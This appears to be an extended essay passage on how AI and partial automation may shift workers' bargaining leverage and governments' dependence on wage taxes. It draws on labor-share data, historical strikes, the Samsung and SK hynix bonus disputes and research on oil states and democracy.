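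Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even be helping it. Fortune (2026) reported that an early translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI may now be having a similar effect on labor by lowering language barriers, which makes it easier for firms to hire abroad.

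AI that can't replace an American call center worker may still let someone in Manila do the job. The American employer's outside option improves in either case, so workers in Ohio would lose bargaining power even as employment in Manila rose. A global headcount wouldn't show that loss.

### What workers have won over AI

The best-known victory came in 2023, after about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The studios had at first offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's source material and from requiring writers to use AI. Studios must also tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees.

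The writers got these terms when no AI could produce a script that a studio would film, so studios couldn't carry on without them. Workers who wait until a machine can do their job will have much less leverage when they ask for the same protection. The contract also ran for only three years, so keeping the terms depends on having enough leverage at the next negotiation, given what AI can do by then.

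For most workers, the more immediate problem is software that supervises them by setting schedules, tracking their pace or flagging them for discipline. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth surveyed unionized US workers about contract provisions on such tools for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. Such a survey can show how members experience the provisions, but it is less suited to showing that they improved treatment, since workers with enough power to win them were probably treated better to begin with. It also leaves out the roughly nine in ten US workers who have no union.

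Automated supervision also weakens workers' leverage, even if it eliminates no jobs. An employer that can see who talks to whom, or which workers slow down on the same afternoon, has an advantage over anyone trying to organize a stoppage. A contract clause that limits surveillance may therefore matter more to a union than its members' complaints about being watched suggest.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) calls for a large-scale response to the AI industry's power and introduces a brief in which Patrick Oakford proposes two labor reforms. The Roosevelt Institute and Equitable Growth both favor stronger unions, and readers have the same reason to allow for that position as for an employers' association's.

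Sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for an entire industry instead of one firm at a time, has a long history in this debate. It would address a weakness of AI clauses. A firm that agrees to keep people in jobs that software could do has higher costs than a competitor that made no such promise, and may lose business to it until the protected jobs disappear anyway. If the whole industry has the same terms, no domestic competitor can undercut them, though foreign competitors and new kinds of business still can.

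Employers have a lot of money at stake in these clauses. Revelio Labs notes that TP, a large call center operator, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%. From the employers' point of view, a clause that blocks such savings makes customers pay more to preserve work that people don't need to do.

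Sceptical economists could add that a clause protecting above-market pay leaves the employer with an incentive to automate, which it will act on as soon as the contract allows. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates weaken part of this objection. If much past automation mainly let employers capture workers' above-market pay, blocking some of it would have cost the economy little and might have made it richer. But the estimates don't identify which projects those were, and a union has strong reasons to oppose the useful ones too.

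### The falling labor share

Commentators usually cite labor's share of national income as a measure of workers' overall position, and in the US it is at a record low. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the official series for nonfarm businesses, which fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It then fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

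A broader measure, wages and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is lower still. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and the year may be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The measure counts the whole economy's income but leaves out what the self-employed earn from their own work. The article attributes the drop mainly to profits, which have grown considerably faster than pay.

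AI can't explain most of the fall in labor's share of US national income. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the share held between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began falling in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). From 2010 it mostly stayed between 54% and 57%. If AI caused the entire drop below that range, it would account for about one of the more than 13 points the share has lost since 1960. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said in an interview for Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) that even recent productivity gains predate AI.

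Autor and Kausik's reassurance about wages applies only if better technology caused the fall in labor's share. Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, how much from automation, and how much from a change in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). For example, if the owner of a small firm stops taking a salary and takes profits instead, labor's share falls even though nobody's work or total income has changed.

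There is a hint in the return on capital. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that US companies' return on capital is unusually high and shifted upward around the pandemic. If firms were only swapping workers for more and more equipment, each additional dollar of equipment would normally earn less. High returns fit better with firms keeping more of what their workers produce. (A new technology that was productive enough could also raise returns, so this isn't decisive.)

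### Whether machines were the main cause

Automation is one of several things that can strengthen employers' bargaining position. A machine improves the employer's outside option, and so does trade if the employer can close a plant and buy the parts from abroad. Concentration among employers worsens the worker's outside option, since a nurse in a town with one hospital can't easily switch employers. Laws that make it harder to strike or form a union reduce the share of the surplus that workers can get, even if neither side's outside option changes.

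Acemoglu and Restrepo make the strongest quantitative case for attributing wage inequality to automation. Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021) reported an earlier estimate of theirs, which linked 50–70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation and ranked it above offshoring, union decline and corporate concentration. Their later figure of 52% is at the low end of that range. But these estimates measure pay gaps between groups of workers, which could widen without any change in what workers as a whole can extract from employers. The part of the 52% that reflects lost bargaining gains is about a tenth of the total rise in those gaps.

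Comparisons between countries are strong evidence against machines being the main cause of union decline. In the 1960s, about three in ten workers in both the US and Canada belonged to a union. About three in ten still do in Canada, but only one in ten do in the US. Factories in the two countries bought much the same equipment, and their car industries were practically one industry. But their labor laws differed, and several Canadian provinces made it much easier to form a union and get a first contract. Sweden has more robots per factory worker than the US, yet around two thirds of its employees are union members.

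The comparison with Canada and Sweden suggests that automation alone did not weaken American unions, but it may have contributed. Agnolin and colleagues' results are from Western Europe, so automation seems to weaken unions even where the law supports them. Automation and union decline also reinforce each other. A firm with a weak union can automate without negotiating, and a union that loses members to automation has less money and fewer votes to defend the laws it depends on.

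The rival explanation, that law and employers did most of the damage, is only partly encouraging. Countries can change labor laws, and can break up or regulate dominant employers, much more easily than they can undo an invention. But the explanation also implies that American workers lost much of their organized strength during decades when the economy could not have run for a week without them. They could still have caused enormous losses by stopping work, but they had no organization able to call enough of them out at once. Partial automation could leave workers in the same position even if their work remained essential.

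## Which workers can still halt production, and whether they act for others

*Forces of Labor* (Silver 2003) divides workers' power into two kinds, using terms from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Associational power comes from acting together, mostly through unions and parties. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, and it takes two forms. Workers have marketplace power if they are hard to replace, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a while without a wage. They have workplace power if a local stoppage spreads, as when a strike at one parts plant idles a whole car company. Workplace power is roughly the same as positional power, the power of workers whose absence stops many other people's work.

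The assembly line reduced workers' marketplace power but increased their workplace power. Newcomers could learn most of the jobs quickly, and Silver notes that early observers were certain the new factories would end labor movements. But a few people in one department could now stop an entire plant. In 1937, strikers at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, turned the dispute in their favor by occupying a single engine plant, according to *Labor Power and Strategy*, New Politics' review of a book by the historian John Womack. The occupation also kept out replacement workers, but it would work less well against software replacements running on a distant server.

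Womack advises organizers to look for the points where one stage of production connects to the next, because production is easiest to interrupt there. The workers at those points needn't be skilled. Womack gives the example of an office tower's janitors, without whom the building soon becomes unusable.

### Measuring positional power

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure positional power in work published posthumously in 1984. Perrone used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other and can be used to trace indirect dependence. If a dollar of bread takes 20 cents of flour, and a dollar of flour takes 10 cents of electricity, then a dollar of bread takes 2 cents of electricity to make the flour, plus whatever the bakery's ovens use. Adding up all these chains gives a rough estimate of how widely a strike in one industry would disrupt others.

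Perrone found that workers in industries where strikes would be more disruptive had somewhat higher wages but were hardly more likely to strike. New Politics suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to raise wages. If so, counting strikes is a poor way to tell which workers have leverage.

Like income shares, the method can understate the importance of an input such as electricity, which may cost a mill only two cents but which the mill can't run without. Samartzidis, Mundt and Schulz (2024), in *Input specificity and labor's bargaining power*, try to measure how hard each product is to replace. They count a product as easy to replace if many industries use it, and as hard to replace if it passes along a chain of specialized users. Across 248 regions in 24 European countries between 2000 and 2010, labor's share of income was higher where industries made the harder-to-replace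 products, even after the researchers controlled for union membership and unemployment.

Specialized products also require specialized skills, so scarce skills may explain part of that result. The assumption that widely used things are easy to replace is more plausible for screws than for electricity. The comparison of Eastern and Western Europe is more informative. Samartzidis and colleagues conclude that Western workers benefited more from a favorable position, probably because they had stronger bargaining institutions.

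Industries are also too coarse a unit for studying AI, because it may replace a port's clerks but not its crane mechanics. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper presented in August 2026, proposes measuring positional power for each occupation by combining US input-output tables with data on which occupations each industry employs.

### Jobs that can stop without stopping the state

Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people could keep their jobs and still lose their leverage. Borretti holds that a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work the state needs. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to coordinate. Borretti expects AI to produce the opposite condition, in which people are educated and in constant contact but do nothing the state materially needs. If every podcaster, personal chef and craft brewer went on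 strike, the army would still have food and fuel.

Borretti takes these jobs from *What will be scarce?*, where Imas argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things they value partly because a person provided them. This "relational" work includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts, and these sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the US. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas and Graelin Mandel found that making an art print one of a kind raised bids by 44% if the print was human-made, but by only 21% if AI had helped to make it.

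The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on the essay, doubts that growing wealth will have this effect. The rich have always spent more on human performers, and people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet almost none of total spending goes to performers. He attributes this to inventors continually coming up with other things to buy.

Even if Imas is right about the number of jobs, those jobs differ greatly in leverage. Imas's list includes nurses and childcare workers as well as boutique fitness instructors. A nurses' strike can lead to deaths, and a childcare strike keeps parents home from other jobs, including running power stations. *How Can Workers Organize Against Capital Today?* (2023) reports that the organizer Jane McAlevey blames gender bias for the usual focus on transport and logistics, and argues that women in health care and education have been the most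 capable of using strategic power. In 2018, for example, West Virginia's teachers, who had no legal right to strike, closed every public school in the state for nine days and won a 5% raise for all state employees.

But nurses have little leverage if a machine can do their work and patients merely prefer a human, because the hospital can use the machine during a strike. The same is true of all the jobs that best fit Imas's forecast, which people keep only because customers like dealing with people.

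Imas's opening example of demand for human service is Starbucks, which cut back on automation and hired more baristas after deciding that customers wanted hospitality. But at the end of 2025, four years after workers at the first store voted to unionize, the baristas' union had won votes at hundreds of stores and still had no contract. Kallas (2026) studied their campaign in *Deepening Our Understanding of Labor Action* and notes that strikes by workers with limited structural power may not force an immediate settlement.

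Borretti also raises a serious objection to the argument. If leverage comes from material work, democracies should have become more authoritarian as people moved into services, and they didn't. Borretti replies that a few people in material work can protect everyone else. France's economy is about 80% services, yet the rest of its workers can paralyze it, and office workers enjoy the benefit without striking themselves. (Truck drivers and dockworkers, whom Borretti credits with this power, actually count as service workers in national statistics. The size of the service sector therefore tells us even less about leverage than Borretti supposes.)

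French strikes don't always succeed, though. In 1995 about three weeks of rail and metro strikes forced the government to abandon changes to public employees' pensions. In 2023 strikes at railways, refineries and power stations failed to stop a rise in the retirement age from 62 to 64. Parliament suspended the increase in 2025, but mainly because a minority government needed Socialist votes. The trains were still essential in 2023, but many commuters could by then work from home, which made a rail strike easier to endure.

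Borretti isn't satisfied with this reply because it is hard to falsify. Democracy might look healthy until machines took over the last of the material work, and then collapse. Industries have often replaced some workers and kept others, and these smaller cases offer a partial test.

### What happened when industries replaced some workers

Coal miners once had about as much positional power as any workers ever have. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal moved in huge quantities along a few narrow routes, from mines through railways and docks to cities, and that workers could cut it off at any junction. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 pushed Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labor reforms.

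Oil needed fewer workers than coal. Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017), summarizing Mitchell's later book, explains that coal required labor at every stage, from the mine to the stokers who fed the furnaces. Underground miners also worked far from supervisors, which made strikes easier to plan. Governments noticed this difference between the fuels, and Winston Churchill, who took over the British navy during strikes in the South Wales coalfield that supplied it, moved its ships to oil, according to Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017).

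British miners went through both stages. They won a large raise in 1972 after power cuts, and their 1974 strike led Prime Minister Edward Heath to call an election, which he lost. By the time they struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal and could burn far more oil in power stations. Many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, power station staff kept the electricity on, and the remaining strikers went back after a year without an agreement. But replacing coal didn't entirely remove workers' leverage over energy. Iran's oil workers cut exports to almost nothing in late 1978, shortly before the shah fled.

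Shipping containers eliminated most of the work of loading cargo by hand, but dockworkers fared differently in different countries. On the US West Coast, their union agreed in 1960 to accept new machinery in return for pensions and a promise that no fully registered worker would lose a job, though casual workers got no such promise. The far smaller workforce that remained could still close every port on the coast. In Britain, the number of registered dockworkers fell from more than 50,000 in the late 1960s to under 10,000 in 1989, while much of the traffic moved to Felixstowe, a port outside the registration scheme. When the government abolished the scheme that year, a national strike collapsed within weeks.

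British newspaper printers lost almost all their leverage when Rupert Murdoch's News International secretly equipped a plant at Wapping in London where journalists could typeset their own stories on computers. About 5,500 print workers went on strike in January 1986, and the company dismissed them. Electricians, journalists and road haulers could each still have stopped the papers, but they kept them running. Members of the electricians' union ran the new plant, most of the journalists accepted a raise and moved there, and the haulers delivered the papers, so the company no longer depended on the rail unions. The printers gave up after a little over a year without getting their jobs back.

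Automation played a smaller part in the American air traffic controllers' strike of 1981. About 13,000 controllers walked out, although the law barred federal employees from striking, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept most flights going under a plan that limited traffic. The controllers were right that they were hard to replace, and the system took years to rebuild its experienced staff, but the government needed only a reduced service from their stand-ins. Airline pilots could have grounded the planes by refusing to fly, but they kept working.

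In three of the four industries, other workers at critical points helped to defeat a strike by continuing to work. The West Coast dockworkers did better because one union covered the whole coast and made its deal before machines had taken over most of the work. These disputes show that an industry can still depend on people without that dependence helping the workers it is replacing, though four famous cases can't show how often replaced workers lose.

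### Where leverage lies now

AI has recently given some of the workers who make its hardware a great deal of leverage. On May 20, 2026, a day before a planned general strike, Samsung Electronics agreed to pay its memory chip staff a special bonus tied to company performance. The union's chair, Choi Seung-ho, had said in April that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won in operating profit, according to a Korean report on his testimony to parliament (Kwon, 2026). That was the union's own estimate, and nobody tested it. A 2024 strike at Samsung had caused little disruption. But *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the new bonus at about $400,000 for some employees, which suggests that Samsung took the threat seriously.

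SK hynix, the other big South Korean maker of memory chips, had already promised employees 10% of operating profit. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reported that the company expected a profit of 250 trillion won in 2026, so the employees' share would come to roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 people. Few workers have ever received so much from a profit-sharing deal. Much of the payout depends on chip prices, though. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023, when a strike would have been much less threatening.

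Workers outside the chip industry can also hold up the construction of chip plants. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reported that a strike by ready-mix concrete truck drivers in June 2026 disrupted construction at Samsung and SK hynix sites. Wet concrete sets within hours, so builders can't stockpile it before a strike. The drivers have nothing like chip engineers' training, but the industry's expansion depended on them for a while.

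About 45,000 dockworkers on the U.S. East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in October 2024. They won a raise of about 62% over six years, and later a contract that limits automation. But when employers locked out workers at Canada's two main railways in August 2024 and at several ports that November, the labor minister sent the disputes to binding arbitration and ordered work to resume.

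In June 2024, during a general strike over the minimum wage, Nigerian union members shut down the national electricity grid. The unions suspended the strike after two days of talks, and in July the government raised the minimum wage from 30,000 to 70,000 naira a month. The victory was modest, since the unions had asked for 494,000 and inflation was above 30%. But most of the people who stood to gain from the raise had no control over the electricity supply.

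Data centers need few permanent staff for the amount of computing they do, and some of those staff work for contractors. Software can shift many computing jobs to another site. A strike at one data center would therefore be fairly easy to work around. Chip plants, regional power grids, and the construction work that every new site needs are harder to do without.

Workers can still disrupt some highly automated workplaces. The researcher Nantina Vgontzas argues that AI-driven management largely cancels the positional power of Amazon's warehouse workers. New Politics disagrees, because people still load and unload the trucks, pick and pack goods, and fix the frequent glitches between machines. Both could be right if those workers can delay packages in one building but Amazon can reroute the orders through another.

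### Bargaining for everyone, or for themselves

Most workers at Samsung Electronics don't make memory chips. Staff in its phone, television and appliance division got a one-off payment of 6 million won each. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that about 18,000 workers left the union over the deal, which would pay some chip employees up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff. The union representing many of the device workers had no seat on the joint bargaining team. Asked in parliament about subcontractors' contribution, Choi said the union would consider it in the 2027 talks.

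There was a reasonable case for sharing more widely. In the hearing Kwon covered, the legislator Woo Jae-jun pointed out that chip workers had received a 4% raise in 2023 despite their division's huge loss, and suggested that profits from the device division had helped pay for it. Choi replied that management had decided to keep investing and preserve jobs. Samsung defends the pay gap by citing the divisions' different results (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). A union on the device side has since demanded extra compensation equivalent to 1,000 Samsung shares per employee.

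Small groups of workers have an incentive to bargain only for themselves, because each person gets less when a payout is shared more widely. SK hynix's 25 trillion won bonus pool comes to about 700 million won per employee, but it would come to less than 900,000 won each if it were shared among the roughly 29 million people with jobs in South Korea. The strikers would take the same risks in either case. A government has a similar incentive to settle with the small group alone. If 5,000 engineers could shut down a country's grid, paying each of them an extra $1 million a year would cost $5 billion. That is under 0.2% of a $3 trillion economy, and probably much cheaper than meeting demands on behalf of everyone else.

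Partial automation makes this problem worse as it concentrates leverage in fewer hands. Each person who keeps a critical job can expect a larger private reward, and the total bribe gets smaller. (A bribe doesn't settle the matter forever, since the engineers can come back for more. That gives the government another reason to automate their jobs.)

Small groups that strike can also hurt other workers. The historian Nelson Lichtenstein found that after the union won recognition at General Motors in 1937, strikes in one department sometimes led to layoffs in the next and damaged solidarity across the workforce. Even a large stoppage may gain little for the wider public. Brazil's truckers blocked roads across the country in 2018 and won a six-month cut in diesel prices, but the government never put the promised minimum freight rates into practice.

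Workers with positional power do sometimes use it for others. *Global Solidarity on the Docks* (Fox-Hodess, 2021) recounts how West Coast dockworkers used theirs after 1934 to help inland warehouse workers organize, and at times refused to ship arms to fascist countries. Others may also benefit without anyone planning it. In January 2019, about ten air traffic controllers did not come to work during a US government shutdown that had left some 800,000 federal employees without pay. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government the same day. The controllers weren't officially on strike, and the shutdown was already unpopular, so their absence was at most the last of several pressures on him.

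These examples are less rare than you would expect from the arithmetic. In most of them, the critical workers shared an organization or a grievance with other people. The dockworkers belonged to a union with a long political tradition, the Nigerian grid workers belonged to a national federation, and the controllers were unpaid along with everyone else. Such ties seem to make critical workers more likely to act for others. Citizens who relied on a few thousand engineers would have good reason to build those ties before they needed the engineers' help.

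Bonuses for South Korea's chip workers have encouraged workers in other industries. The Straits Times reports that similar demands are spreading to carmakers and heavy industry, including some for job protection against AI. But these demands will work only where employers also fear a strike.

### What coordination takes

A critical position gives workers little leverage without a union or something like it. Colombia's dockworkers had a powerful national union until the government privatized the ports in the early 1990s. The union collapsed, and three decades later the dockworkers were still fighting for basic recognition, according to *No Magic Bullet* (Fox-Hodess, 2023), even though they were as important to the country's trade as ever.

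Union size still matters even to workers who could do most of the damage alone. Lee (2026), in *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback*, reported that Samsung's largest union tried to win over staff in the non-memory chip divisions after losing its majority. A union that wants to speak for the whole workforce has some reason to offer something to workers with less leverage, but it may not keep them. By November, workers were forming a sixth union at the company, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026).

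Strikers also need money to live on, so the people who most need a raise may be least able to hold out for one, as the title of Cyprus Mail's *Low-paid workers feel they cannot afford to strike* (2025) suggests. Italy is the only advanced country where real wages fell between 1990 and 2020, yet strikes over pay there are rare and seldom last more than a day.

Partial automation could make a strike easier to fund, because only the critical workers would have to stop. If 10,000 of them went on strike and needed $200 a day each, 10 million supporters could cover the $2 million daily total with 20 cents a day each. Relational workers, who can't halt much production themselves, could contribute this way to a strike by those who can. The payments would also give critical workers a reason to consider what their supporters wanted. No country has yet had to try this on a national scale. A government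 could also freeze the fund, as a British court did with printers' union assets during the Wapping dispute.

Workers whose strikes can do the most damage also have the greatest need for public support. Fox-Hodess started with a view close to Womack's, that organization mostly follows from a strategic position, but concluded the opposite after studying ports. A dock strike hurts other workers as well as employers, so the public may turn against it, which makes it much easier for a government to break. In Portugal, a coalition that included the unemployed helped dockworkers resist an attempt to open their jobs to non-union competition, as did a threatened boycott by Spanish dockworkers. In Chile, students supported striking dockworkers after arrests and beatings on the picket lines, and the dockworkers later struck in support of the students.

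The law often protects strikes least when they would do the most harm. About 400 workers at Samsung Biologics, a contract drug manufacturer, began a partial strike in November 2026 after more than six months of talks. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*, reports that there was little risk of serious disruption because a court had ordered key manufacturing operations to continue at normal levels. South Korea's labor ministry has issued guidance that bonuses set as a fixed percentage of profit can't be the subject of a labor dispute, which would rule out strikes over deals like SK hynix's. In the US, President George W. Bush used a 1947 law to intervene in a West Coast port dispute in 2002, and Congress and President Biden blocked a national rail strike in 2022.

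Some of these limits are easy to defend, since patients who need a drug have no part in a dispute over the pay of the workers who make it. But if automation leaves leverage mainly with workers in essential services, ordinary limits on strikes in those services could take away most of what remains of the right to strike. The air traffic controllers lost their careers after defying such rules. West Virginia's teachers also defied them but won. They had public support, and the state had no substitutes to send into thousands of classrooms.

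Workers also need to plan a stoppage without their opponents finding out who is organizing it. Borretti thinks AI could assign the equivalent of an intelligence analyst to every person, and suggests that surveillance and censorship kept Soviet citizens from using leverage they otherwise had. A smaller critical workforce is easier to watch. An employer or government that identified a few dozen organizers in time could prevent a strike without replacing any of the thousands who would have joined it.

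## What governments lose when less revenue comes from wages

A government that taxes all pay at 30% gains when people earn more, whether or not anyone threatens to strike. Suppose it spends $10,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $50,000 in today's money. The government gets back $15,000 in tax. Clinics, roads and honest courts can pay for themselves in much the same way. If automation halves the extra pay that schooling brings, the government gets back only $7,500, less than it spent, and it will fund the schooling only if it wants educated citizens for some other reason.

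That stake differs from leverage, which taxpayers have if the government finds it hard to collect taxes without their cooperation. The government may then have to offer them something in return, such as a say in how it spends the money.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people make them money and because people can affect whether those organizations stay in power. AI that replaced most labor would remove the first reason. Governments would get their revenue from taxing AI companies and would cut funding for schools and hospitals, which would no longer bring them a return. Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that nobody with money would have a reason to pay for the school.

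Their model is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. They expect AI to be worse than oil because it will keep improving, because it will replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as the economy, and because it can't run out. If AI replaces only some labor and then stops improving, the first reason no longer applies, the second applies only in part, and the third still holds. A government living on AI profits would therefore have less reason to develop other industries than Saudi Arabia, whose oil income will decline.

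Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They put oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining at about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. These shares are hard to interpret as a warning sign, because Norway and Congo have similar figures but are governed very differently.

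### A worked example

Suppose a government taxes labor income at 30% and capital income at 20%, and has no other taxes. As labor's share of national income falls, its revenue changes like this:

| Labor share | Tax from labor, % of income | Tax from capital, % of income | Total, % of income | Labor's part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 69% |
| 40% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 50% |
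| 20% | 6% | 16% | 22% | 27% |

Every $100 that moves from wages to profits costs this government $10. It can make up the loss if automation also makes the economy grow, or it can raise the tax on capital. If the labor share falls to 40%, the government would need an economy 8% larger or a capital tax of about 23%. If the share falls to 20%, it would need an economy 18% larger or a capital tax of about 25%.

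Raising taxes on the remaining workers would be much harder. *Position*, the 2026 paper on token taxes, takes a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a fraction of GDP:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of GDP at a labor share of 60% to about 17% at a labor share of 20%, which is less than the 18% workers were paying initially.

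At first, the government has good reason to protect wages. That reason remains as labor's share of income falls, because a dollar of wages always brings in more tax than a dollar of profit, but other considerations start to outweigh it. At a 60% labor share, the government would lose 6.9% of its revenue if taxable wages fell by a tenth, and 3.1% if taxable profits did. At a 20% share, the figures are 2.7% and 7.3%. A finance minister would therefore worry much more about owners of capital moving abroad at the lower share, and would be less willing to antagonize them.

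Growth can protect the budget without protecting workers' leverage. If the economy tripled while labor's share fell to 20%, workers would pay as much tax as before, but the government could lose all of that tax and still have nearly twice its original revenue.

### The example against real budgets

The 30% rate on labor is realistic. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), the average member country in 2023 collected 8.2% of GDP in personal income tax, 8.8% in social security contributions and 0.5% in payroll taxes. Wages supplied between 60% and 80% of personal income tax in 15 of the 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) broke it down by source. If wages supply 70% of personal income tax and employees earn about half of GDP, the average tax rate on labor is 30%.

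A 20% tax rate on capital looks a little high. Corporate taxes brought in 3.8% of GDP and property taxes 1.7%, and personal taxes on dividends, rents and similar income add perhaps another 0.6%. If capital receives about 40% of GDP, these taxes amount to a rate of roughly 15%. Hourani, Millar-Powell and colleagues, in *The taxation of labour vs. capital income*, also found that many countries tax capital income more lightly than wages, even after counting the tax that companies pay. At a 15% rate, total revenue in the example would fall from 24% of income to 18%.

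The example's biggest omission is consumption taxes, which supply nearly a third of OECD revenue. In the European Union, labor taxes made up 51.5% of revenue in 2024, consumption taxes 26.8% and capital taxes 21.6%, according to the European Commission's *Tax revenue rebounds in 2024 after decade-low in 2023* (2026). Without consumption taxes, labor's share would be 70%, almost exactly where the example starts. Consumption taxes would soften the fall, because governments collect them from anyone who buys things. But most people's spending comes out of their wages, so revenue from these taxes still depends on work.

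Chile and Colombia both get less than 15% of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions combined, and both hold competitive elections. A low share of revenue from taxes on wages evidently doesn't end a democracy by itself. However, Chile raises more than 40% of its revenue from value added tax, much of which workers pay when they buy things.

So far, governments are relying more on taxes from workers. The OECD (2025) found that personal income tax accounted for half of the rise in member countries' tax revenue relative to GDP between 2011 and 2023, although the share of personal income tax that comes from wages fell in most of the countries with data. Taxes on labor rose again in 2025, reaching their highest level since 2018 for all eight household types that the OECD (2026) tracks.

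The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) explains that governments that need money turn to labor taxes because they can raise them "without incurring prohibitive political costs". This counts against the view that wage taxes give workers much leverage. Workers can vote against a tax increase, but few can move abroad to avoid it, and they can't easily withhold a tax that their employer deducts.

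### Refusing to work and refusing to pay

The share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages is a poor measure of how much a government would lose if people stopped working, because a strike also reduces the profits that the government taxes. In the earlier example, 90% of human work stops, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the remaining workers keep their old pay. Government revenue then falls by 86% at a labor share of 60%. At a labor share of 20%, it still falls by 67%, even though taxes on wages supply only 27% of revenue. With an elasticity of 2, machines can produce much more without workers, and the loss at a 20% share is 31%.

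Under partial automation, a government could get most of its revenue from taxing machine owners and still depend heavily on people's work. It would gain less from raising the average worker's pay, so it might well neglect schools that train people for jobs machines now do. But it would still have reason to train the electricians and nurses the rest of the economy couldn't do without. The intelligence curse would affect workers in automated occupations first.

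### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the best evidence on what happens when governments don't need their citizens' taxes. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The usual explanations are that a government with oil money doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and that it can spend the money on patronage and repression. Only the first involves a loss of leverage. A government that AI had made rich could pay for patronage and repression even if every citizen still paid tax.

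Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the whole finding. Countries with oil might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, such as their history before anyone found it. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for growing reliance on oil and minerals to make them less democratic.

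Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that each side was right about a different period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments seized control of oil profits from foreign companies. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of those profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

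Andersen and Ross also point out that oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but more slowly than other countries. Oil therefore looked harmless when these states were compared only with their own past. The timing makes Andersen and Ross's account fairly convincing, since a fixed feature of these countries couldn't explain why they fell behind only then. But the two estimate that oil explains only about 3–4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within the countries it affects.

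### How much independence is too much?

Partial automation would make a government partly independent of its workers, so it matters whether a moderate amount of oil money does moderate harm. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) comes closest to an answer. It measures how much of a government's revenue comes from ordinary taxes, rather than how much oil the country produces. It leaves out foreign aid and counts taxes on oil and mining companies as resource money. The data cover 159 countries between 1990 and 2010.

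The table gives their estimates for a typical developing country that isn't in a civil war.

| Ordinary taxes as a share of revenue | Yearly chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy | Yearly chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
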